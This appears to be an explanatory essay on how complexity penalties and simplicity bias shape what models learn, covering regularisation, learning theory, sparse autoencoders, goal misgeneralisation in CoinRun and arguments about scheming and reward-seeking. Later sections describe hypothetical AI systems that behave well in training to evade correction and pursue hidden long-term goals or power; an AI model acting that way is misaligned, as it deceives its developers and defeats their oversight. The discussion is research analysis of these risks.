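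The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, because those forecasts never receive a score. In Hudson's stricter version, the decision-maker deliberately picks actions on which the forecasters disagree. Perfectly informed forecasters never disagree in equilibrium, so this rule never leads to a worse decision. Real forecasters with different information would often disagree honestly, and the decision-maker would then have to take the disputed actions even when others looked better.

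## What does a penalty on complexity do to what a model learns?

A penalty on a model's weights leaves no room for misreporting. But developers have to decide which property to count as complexity, and penalizing one property may have little effect on the others.

### Kinds of simplicity

People call at least five different properties "simplicity":

| Property | What makes a model complex | What the property belongs to |
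|---|---|---|
| Small weights | A large sum of squared weights | One network with its particular weights |
| Few active units | Many units responding to the same input | One network on given inputs |
| Short description | Many symbols needed to write the model down | One model in a chosen language |
| Nearly linear function | An output that bends a lot as the input changes | One function |
| Low capacity | Enough flexibility to fit almost any labels | A whole class of models |

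Even in a tiny network, smaller weights do not always mean a simpler function. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. With a and b both at 1, the squared weights sum to 2. With a at 10 and b at 0.1, they sum to 100.01, but the output is the same for every input. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the first setting.

*Capacity* is the least intuitive of the five. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points yes or no, some classifier in the class reproduces those labels. The size of the largest set that a class can shatter is its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. For example, three points in the plane that don't lie on one line can be labeled in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in every case. No set of four points can be shattered by straight lines, so straight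 lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3.

Counting adjustable numbers can give a very different answer from measuring capacity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels, a classical result that Sterkenburg (2026) repeats in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. Conversely, a class of three very complicated polynomials has low capacity, because three models can't fit many different sets of labels.

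### Simplicity without a penalty

Training can favour simple models even without a penalty on complexity. In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) distinguish *explicit regularisation*, which developers build into the objective, from *implicit regularisation*, which the training algorithm produces.

Suppose a model outputs the sum of two weights, and its only training example requires that sum to be 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error raises them equally, because the error always has the same slope for each, and they stop at (1, 1). This is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. The result depends on the starting point, and gradient descent from (3, 0) stops at (2.5, −0.5) instead.

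An explicit penalty makes the model fit its data less well, whereas the implicit preference only selects among models that fit equally well. For example, if developers add the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, the best weights are 2/3 each, and the model outputs 1.33 instead of 2.

### Does the penalty fade as data accumulate?

*Ridge regression* fits a line with a penalty on squared weights. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, every x is 1 or −1, and the model is y = wx. With N examples, the summed squared error is N(w − 2)². If developers add 10w², the best weight is

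w = 2N / (N + 10)

The learned weight is 1 with 10 examples, 1.82 with 100 and 1.98 with 1,000. The penalty is equivalent to adding ten imaginary examples with y = 0, so it acts like prior evidence that the weight is small, which real data eventually outweigh.

Now suppose the developers minimise the average squared error plus w². The best weight is then 1, whether there are ten examples or ten million. The penalty has the same effect as adding an imaginary example for every real one, so it holds the weight down however much data there is.

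Without noise, a single example would reveal the right weight and any penalty would only do harm. Penalties can help when the data are noisy. Suppose random noise with a variance of 40 affects each y. The table gives the average squared distance between the learned weight and 2:

| What training minimises | 10 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 4.00 | 0.040 |
| Summed squared error + 10w² | 2.00 | 0.0396 |
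| Average squared error + w² | 2.00 | 1.01 |

With ten examples, each penalty halves the error. With a thousand, the fading penalty has little effect, but the standing penalty makes the error about 25 times as large as with no penalty.

This suggests a test for developers who value simplicity only as a means to good prediction. If the penalty still keeps the model from reaching the best-predicting weights when data are plentiful, it no longer serves that purpose. It might still make sense for developers who want small weights for a separate reason.

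In ordinary weight decay with a fixed λ, the penalty stays equally strong relative to the average loss as the training set grows. Each update combines the slope of the penalty with the slope of the loss on one example, which on average is the slope of the average loss. Developers can make the penalty fade by using examples kept out of training to choose λ again whenever they get more data. In the noisy example, the best multiplier for the average-error version is 10/N, or 1 for ten examples and 0.01 for a thousand.

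### Occam's razor in learning theory

*Occam's razor* is the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Statistical learning theory supports a version of it without assuming that the truth is simple.

A classifier's *training error* is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its *true error* is its chance of getting a new example wrong. For a classifier chosen in advance, the two are nearly equal if the sample is large enough. But training picks the classifier after seeing the examples, and among very many candidates some will fit those examples by luck.

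Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that training error is a reliable guide to true error for every classifier in a class at once if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to keep the class simple. But the simplest possible class has only one classifier, which leaves nothing to learn from the data.

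*Structural risk minimisation* is a less drastic approach. Developers arrange classes in a sequence, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubics, and choose the classifier with the lowest value of

training error + c × √((d + log(1/v) + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here d is the VC dimension of the classifier's class, v is a weight the developers gave that class beforehand, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, m is the number of examples, and c is a constant.

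The penalty shrinks as the number of training examples, m, grows. Suppose that with 100 examples, a complex class has a penalty 0.10 higher than a simple one, while its best classifier has a training error 0.03 lower. The learner then picks the simple class. With 10,000 examples, the penalties differ by only 0.01, so the learner picks the complex class if its training error is still 0.03 lower.

Sterkenburg argues that this justifies trading fit for simplicity as a means to an end. Developers working with a rich set of classes have to penalise capacity if they want a guarantee that training error indicates true error and that they will find nearly the best available classifier. The argument doesn't assume that simple classifiers are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald's point that a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Starting with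 simple models and moving to complex ones as data arrive can be clever even if the truth turns out to be complex.

The justification has several limits, which Sterkenburg largely acknowledges. The theory doesn't determine how to arrange the classes. Putting straight lines before quadratic curves strengthens the guarantee if the best classifier is a straight line and weakens it otherwise. Developers must also fix the arrangement before they see the data, because afterwards they could always define a class containing only the curve that passes through every point and call that curve simple.

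The proof also has a gap. Sterkenburg shows that simply minimising training error can't provide the guarantee for a rich set of classes, but no theorem rules out every other method that doesn't penalise complexity. Cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly test models on parts of the data left out of training, might be one such method that provides the guarantee.

The justification for penalising complexity therefore supports a weaker claim than "simpler models predict better". It supports a penalty on the capacity of a class of models, where the penalty is chosen in advance and shrinks as the amount of data grows. Weight decay in a neural network instead penalises the weights of a single model, and developers usually set its strength by trial and error.

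### Models that fit perfectly and still predict well

Modern neural networks raise a harder problem, because they often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines attempts to explain this.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, although no pattern linked them to the images. The same networks, trained on the real labels, recognised new images well. If training could only reach a simple class of models, it couldn't have fitted the random labels. So low capacity doesn't explain the networks' success on real images.

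Explicit penalties also don't explain why the models do well on new data. When the experimenters turned off weight decay and two other common regularisers, accuracy on new images fell slightly but remained very good. Later experiments showed that making models larger can reduce their errors on new data even after they are large enough to fit every training example.

Noisy labels show why the classical guarantees can't apply to such models. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new labels, however many examples it trains on.

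Many researchers now attribute the networks' success to an implicit bias toward simple models among those that fit the data perfectly. Mikhail Belkin, for example, suggests choosing the smoothest function that fits and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this argument relies on the authority of the older one but lacks its proof. The classical theorem concerns the capacity of a class of models, whereas the new explanations appeal to the smoothness, small weights or short description of an individual model. The length of a description depends on the language, and one can always design a language in which a given model has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking any such property of a single model to good prediction.

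Generalization bounds based on weight size use the trained model's weights to pick out a class of models, then prove something about that class. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, these bounds are usually too loose to be informative. Some bounds based on compression are tight enough to be useful, but only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in a language chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data.

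The preference for simplicity could still be the right explanation. Perhaps the world has simple patterns, or people collect and label data in ways that make simple patterns common, or both are true in some fields and not in others. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't endorse any of these options. Each is a claim about particular data, so finding out whether simplicity helps requires experiments.

### When learners give up a simple feature

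Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict which features of the data a network will use. They compare it with an idealised learner that minimises

bits needed to describe the model + N × average number of wasted bits per example

where wasted bits measure how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. The cost of the model is fixed, while the cost of poor predictions grows with the number of examples, as in the ridge example with a fading penalty.

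In a hypothetical task of telling water birds from land birds, a shortcut model that looks only at the background takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per photo, while a model that looks at the bird takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. A learner that minimizes the total number of bits would choose the shortcut up to 2,500 photos and the bird model after that, when saving 0.4 bits per photo outweighs the extra 1,000 bits of description. If developers doubled the weight on description length, the switch would come at 5,000 photos. If the weight grew in proportion to the number of photos, as it does with a standing penalty, more data might never produce a switch. The learner would keep the shortcut for any number of photos if the weight on each bit of description were above 0.0004 bits per photo.

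To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained up to three clues. The digit's shape determined the correct answer in every group of images, or environment. Its colour was easy to learn, but the link between colour and answer varied between environments. A small pattern at the edge of the image strongly predicted the answer in the training environments, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use it.

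They estimated the complexity of each clue by how much extra loss a network incurs while learning to use it, with the other clues shuffled so that they carried no information. By this measure, a clue is simple if a network learns to use it from few examples. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one clue at a time in the test images to see which clue each network relied on.

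When networks could use either colour or shape, they used colour while data were scarce and switched to shape when they had more, which made them more robust. When they could use either shape or the edge patterns, they used shape with an intermediate amount of data and switched to the patterns with more. This second switch made them less robust, because the patterns could fail in a new environment.

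Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the colour clue made networks switch away from it sooner, and the theory predicts that adding more edge patterns delays the switch to them. The switches were more gradual in real networks than in the idealised learner, probably because a network can rely partly on each clue.

The high correlation is less surprising than it would be with an independent measure of complexity, because the estimate already reflects how quickly networks learn each clue. The theory was still needed to calculate the switching point from that estimate and the clue's predictive value. The task was also artificial, with clues that the experimenters could separate cleanly.

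Even so, the two cases show that favoring simplicity helps performance in new conditions when the reliable feature is simpler than its rival, and hurts when the reliable feature is more complex. A penalty on complexity favors the simpler feature in both cases, since it contains no information about which features will remain reliable.

### Turning a measure of simplicity into a penalty

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used how much a network's output bends between two inputs both to evaluate networks and to train them. They call their measure of this bending the *effective degree*.

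Researchers can measure a network's complexity by blending one image gradually into another and recording the network's output along the way. They fit a polynomial to these outputs, multiply the size of each coefficient by the degree of its term, and add up the results to get the effective degree. If the coefficients are 0.5 for the degree-one term and 0.1 for the degree-three term, the effective degree is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8. Averaging over many pairs of images gives a score for the network. Unlike the sum of squared weights, this score stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function the network computes.

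As a measure, the effective degree worked well. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network with 27 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the other measures they tried. The size of the weights pointed the wrong way, since networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps. (This doesn't mean that enlarging a network's weights would improve it, because the different settings could have affected both.)

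They then added λ times the effective degree to the training loss. These are some of the results:

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training recipe | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP model, ImageNet | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Same CLIP model, average of five altered test sets | 53.7% | 55.3% |
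| RTE, a test of understanding sentence pairs | 70.3% | 71.1% |

ImageNet is a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10, and CLIP is a model already trained on images and text. On CIFAR-10, the baseline network already used weight decay, which penalises large weights, so penalising bends gave a further gain. Part of that gain came from a modification that puts the correct labels at the two ends of each path, but accuracy was still 90.0% without it. On text, the gains were small compared with the differences between repeated runs. The penalty also helped game-playing agents do better on levels they hadn't seen in training.

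In one check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real images at the ends of the paths with random pixels. The resulting score tracked the accuracy gap almost as well, but using it as a penalty gave no improvement. Presumably, when a network isn't trained on the score, one whose output is smooth between random images tends to be smooth between real ones too. But training on the score can reduce the bends between random images without making the function simpler where real images lie. The comparison isn't perfect, because the team checked the correlation on one type of network and the penalty on another.

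The effective-degree penalty adds a fixed multiple of the score to an average loss, so in form it is a standing demand. But the experimenters chose λ separately for different tasks, from 0.3 for one text task to 7 in one CIFAR-10 configuration, which kept the penalty tied to how well the model predicted. They also found that the penalty can fail when the simpler features are easier to exploit but less reliable, as Marty and colleagues' theory would suggest.

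### Sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability

Researchers also use simplicity penalties to make models easier to understand. They train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on a language model's internal activity. It approximates each pattern of activity as a combination of entries, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity term, which penalises the number or strength of active latents. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept.

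*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sparsity as a proxy for interpretability and lists several ways that optimizing hard for it backfires. For instance, a general latent for punctuation marks may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

A less visible failure is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia. A natural dictionary would have one latent for India and another for Asia, both active for the word "India". But the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent if the India latent also carries the information about Asia. The other latent then means "Asia except India". A researcher may label it "Asia" and later be puzzled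 that it is inactive for some Asian countries.

Absorption reduces a sparsity penalty, whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or on their total strength. Suppose the India and Asia parts of the activity are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. The natural dictionary uses two latents with a total strength of 2. A single combined latent that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activity with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the combined latent gives a lower total loss.

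*C²R* (2026) proves that, for two latents and at equal reconstruction quality, two common ways of enforcing sparsity on each example strictly favour splitting and absorption over the ideal dictionary. Better optimisation can't solve this problem, because the distorted dictionary scores better on the objective. *C²R* instead adds a term computed across the examples in a batch, to encourage each latent to represent a whole concept.

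The strength of the penalty can also determine which concepts get their own latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a case that they also call absorption, in which related concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction. If k such concepts are active together, giving each its own latent costs kλ. A single shared latent costs only λ, but it misses what distinguishes the concepts, which adds kα² to the reconstruction error, where α is the size of each concept's distinctive part. The shared latent is cheaper when

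λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². In artificial data, this formula predicted the switch point to within 15% in all 30 cases tested. Concepts with small distinctive parts have the lowest thresholds, so they disappear first as λ rises.

The sparsity score doesn't reveal the India kind of absorption in real models, because absorption improves the score. Researchers therefore need a separate way to tell whether a concept is present. One method uses the first letters of words. Researchers train a simple classifier to detect from the language model's activity whether a word starts with, for example, S, and they find the latents that normally activate on such words. They then look for words where the classifier detects the S but those latents don't activate, and check whether another latent carries the information.

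The effect of a penalty also depends on what it acts on. Gated autoencoders decide separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and their usual penalty doesn't act on some of the settings that control strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when such autoencoders were trained on GPT-2, an early language model, from different random starting points, only 11% of the fifty most important latents recurred. Adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%. Reconstruction also improved slightly, although the average number of active latents rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

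## Does a preference for simplicity influence which goals a model acquires?

Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits. The networks could rely on colour or shape, and which one they used affected only their answers. When a model takes actions, a similar ambiguity can affect what it tries to achieve.

### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a video game called CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters later put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

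They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward. Walking into the first enemy would have been a capability failure instead.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward can't explain why the agent learned the second. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn. A goal may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or because it is denser, meaning the agent makes progress on it more often. Going right probably has both advantages, since the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin and nearly every step counts as progress. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and it didn't measure how complex either goal was for the network.

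The success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. An agent that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

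Even "go right" may be too simple a description of what the agent learned. The agent had an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location.

In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. The digit classifiers also used colour first when data were scarce.

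Simplicity explains a third test less well. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A key isn't obviously simpler than a chest. Perhaps the agent learned to value keys because they had been scarce.

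A little more variety in training can change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

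### Why the shortest goal may be the wrong one

Two years before these experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gave a theoretical reason to expect simple goals in models that search internally for actions that score well on some objective.

The argument's first step is that pressure for short descriptions favours models that search. Suppose a training process looks for the shortest program that solves one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a general method for finding paths is fairly short. The process might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even though training used only one.

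The same pressure then acts on the program's objective. Many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data, so some are probably shorter to describe than it is. The paper compares this with human evolution. For people to care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an innate model of DNA, because nothing early humans could see revealed that it existed. Caring about food and pain takes a much shorter description, since both are closely tied to the senses.

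Penalising computing time instead of length discourages internal search, but where a model searches anyway, it favours goals that are quick to evaluate. For example, a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out how stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation.

The simplest goal may also be the right one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that when a language model is trained on human feedback that is nearly right, the simplest way to fit the feedback may be to adopt the intended behaviour and ignore the errors. This seems most plausible when the errors follow no pattern, because the model would need a long list of exceptions to reproduce them. But if raters consistently prefer confident answers, "sound confident" may be a simpler rule than "be right".

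Designers can also try to rule out simpler rival goals by including training situations in which each rival earns less reward than the intended goal. The paper on learned optimisation warns that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets longer. If goals are written as strings of bits, there are about a million strings shorter than 20 bits and about a billion shorter than 30. But this count overstates the number of training situations needed, because one situation can rule out many rivals. For example, a coin in the middle of a level counts against every goal that sends the agent straight to the right-hand wall.

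*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for such situations. A second program keeps adjusting the training levels to increase the agent's *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. If the agent runs past a coin it could easily have collected, its regret is high, so similar levels become more common. Choosing levels only because the agent scores badly can fail, since no agent could score well in some levels. The method reduced goal misgeneralisation by changing the evidence in training rather than the strength of any preference for simplicity.

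### Simple goals and scheming

Better evidence may not help if a model understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly to serve another goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to reach corner B of a room as often as possible in five rounds, but its designers want it to go to corner A. They can change its goal only after the first or second round. If it goes to B in the first round, they correct it and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both of those rounds, it can go to B in the other three.

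*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a *schemer* as a model that does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of getting one if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

A model that does well because it shares the designers' goal must have that goal or something close to it. A schemer behaves well now because doing so helps it achieve a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. If training favours simple goals, it can therefore produce a schemer with a very simple one.

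Carlsmith complains that people often make this argument without saying what they mean by simplicity, and he distinguishes several meanings. *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code, which depends on the programming language. *Parameter simplicity* is how few of its adjustable numbers the network uses for the algorithm. He finds this meaning more useful because parameters saved on one task can improve performance on another, which explains why training might favour simplicity. *Trivial simplicity* just means that a hypothesis seemed likely to begin with, so saying that simpler hypotheses are likelier adds nothing.

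He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model.

A schemer couldn't leave out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It could save parameters only in how it connects a concept it already has to its motivation. Carlsmith asks why it should take more parameters to pursue a complex concept, such as the Japanese aesthetic of *wabi-sabi*, than a simple one, such as pleasure, once a model has learned both. Even if a model had 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters.

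Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to stop. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps of computation available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's computing, while even the generous estimate of the saving is 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith says the comparison is rough. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work or remember the conclusion, and nobody knows how training trades off parameters against computing time.

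He also doubts the argument's predictions. If training strongly favoured simple goals regardless of their connection to the training tasks, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe. One could reply that goals become simpler for a model when they come up often in training, but then the intended goal would become simpler too.

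*Scheming AIs* also questions whether the preference for simplicity should extend to goals. If training favours simple patterns because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explains a preference for simple beliefs but not for simple goals, since (leaving aside some views about morality) there is no true goal for a simple guess to match.

### One short goal against many longer ones

In Carlsmith's estimate, the saving looks negligible because it is such a small part of the network. That is reasonable if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters. But if every extra bit halved a goal's chance of being selected, a 50-bit advantage would multiply that chance by about a quadrillion, regardless of the network's size. Carlsmith considers this possibility and sees no reason to think that training favors simplicity that strongly.

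The halving rule still helps separate two arguments that people often conflate. Under it, a goal ten bits shorter than a rival starts with 1,024 (2^10) times the rival's weight. But 1,024 such rivals together have the same weight as the short goal, and 10,000 have nearly ten times as much.

A *simplicity argument* compares individual goals, while a *counting argument* adds up all the goals in a group, so the two can support different conclusions. Suppose a model could acquire either one short goal, which is the intended one, or any of 10,000 longer goals that would lead it to scheme, each a thousandth as likely as the short one. The intended goal is the most likely single goal, but the chance of getting a schemer is about 91%.

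Training evidence can change these odds. For an idealised learner, ten observations cancel a longer goal's ten-bit disadvantage if each is twice as likely under that goal as under the shorter one. No number of observations that fit both goals equally well will change the odds, so training levels with the coin always on the right can't change them.

The *strict counting argument* gives every possible model equal weight. It holds that more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doubts this inference. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one kind of model even if there are more possible models of the other kind.

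Large numbers of schemers also matter less if training can select strongly against them. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to 1, a hundred training steps that each halved the ratio would make the two groups equal, and a large training run may have over a million steps. But more steps help only if something about schemers, such as their extra reasoning, makes them do worse in training.

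Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. Many different goals could lead to scheming, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid all of them, so he thinks scheming deserves a substantial probability. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because most functions that fit the training data fail on other data. In one of their examples, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems generalised to new ones, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong.

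Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and the networks scored near-perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on a test set. The same kind of network, trained normally, reached 98.5% on the test set. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit, and they put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

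They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "A random goal" is similarly ambiguous until someone specifies how goals arise.

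The best reply is to count settings of the network instead of functions. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose a model has 100 bits of memory. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2^80 different settings. A 30-bit program appears in only 2^70, 1/1,024 as many. Counting settings therefore gives programs the same relative weights as a rule that halves a program's weight for every extra bit.

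Such a weighted count doesn't predict overfitting, because a program that memorises its examples uses up many bits and so appears in fewer settings than a short program for addition. The overfitting example therefore refutes only counts that weight all functions equally. To show with a weighted count that schemers are likely, someone would have to estimate how many bits different goals take up in a real network, and how training differs from picking settings at random.

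Another commenter uses the coin experiment against the cruder kind of counting. A huge number of strange goals would fit training levels in which 2% of the coins are in random places, yet the agents learned to go for the coin. The reply in the same discussion is that these agents were far too limited to scheme. If a model could scheme, almost any goal would fit every training level, because the model would collect the coin to avoid correction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that varying the training levels can fix ordinary goal misgeneralisation, but poor evidence about scheming.

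Belrose and Pope also question whether goals have lengths that can be compared. In the simplicity argument, a model consists of a picture of the world, a planner and a separate goal, and only the goal varies. Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn a mixture of habits triggered by different situations, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal. The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic had learned different things, fits this description fairly well. But the objection would be weaker for a future model that explicitly represented a goal and planned how to reach it.

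### What experiments have varied

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied a complexity penalty or model size and measured which goal the model learns. The case for a link between simplicity and goals therefore rests on argument and on comparisons with classifiers, although researchers have directly measured how training data affects goals.

The closest experiments involve supervised learning, in which the right answer comes with each example. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changes how strongly networks favour simple functions by altering the rule that turns each unit's input into its output. In some of its tasks, networks rely on misleading shortcuts, but none of the tasks examines what an agent pursues. Marty and colleagues, who also tested classifiers rather than agents, point out that limiting the amount of data can work like a complexity penalty.

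Researchers could test the effect of simplicity directly by training CoinRun agents with different complexity penalties and counting how many levels with randomly placed coins each agent needs before it stops running past the coins. If "get the coin" takes more bits to describe than "go right", doubling the weight on description length would double the number of such levels that Marty and colleagues' idealised learner needs. If the number didn't change with the penalty in real agents, that would be evidence against the idea that a preference for simplicity determined which goal they learned.

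## Does a model come to pursue the score it is trained on?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level, which coincided with its reward in training. A language model could instead learn to pursue the reward itself, because it can know that something grades its answers. *Reward-seeking* means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Suppose one model reports honest confidence because it expects a grader to reward honesty, and another because it has learned to be candid. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both give the same reports and get the same scores.

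### What a reward strengthens

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that describing a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise its reward, as textbooks often do, confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained agent pursues. Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those decisions came from thoughts about seeing friends or about a nearby pizza shop, not about reward, so the person comes to like pizza evenings. Someone who went out thinking how rewarding the pizza would be might become a little more interested in reward itself.

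Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and which later works out that the button changes its future behaviour. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want to seize the button, since training strengthened whatever helped it to recognise and pick up rubbish, and pressing the button never helped it do that. If the robot can plan, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to keep pressing it, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

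Turner first wrote in the essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so gradually shapes how the agent thinks. An update changes the weights in whatever way makes the rewarded action more probable, which doesn't necessarily strengthen the reasoning that produced the action. The pizza story is therefore a plausible picture of training, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

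Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. He is replying to a common objection that training keeps whatever earns a high reward, so it must eventually produce agents that want reward. The maze with red doors is one example of his point. Evolution is another, since it selected people for spreading their genes without making many of them care about that directly.

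This reply refutes the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but reward-seeking is still possible, and it has an advantage when training covers many tasks. Habits for solving mazes get stronger only when the model trains on mazes, while a habit of working out what will earn reward could help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets. Turner raises this possibility himself and answers that training on many tasks selects equally hard for agents that just do the rewarded activities.

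Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will find the behaviour with the highest reward, assuming, roughly, that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that a person who never takes cocaine doesn't learn to crave it, however large the reward would be, and that a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Even where the theorems apply, they describe what the agent does but don't explain why it does it.

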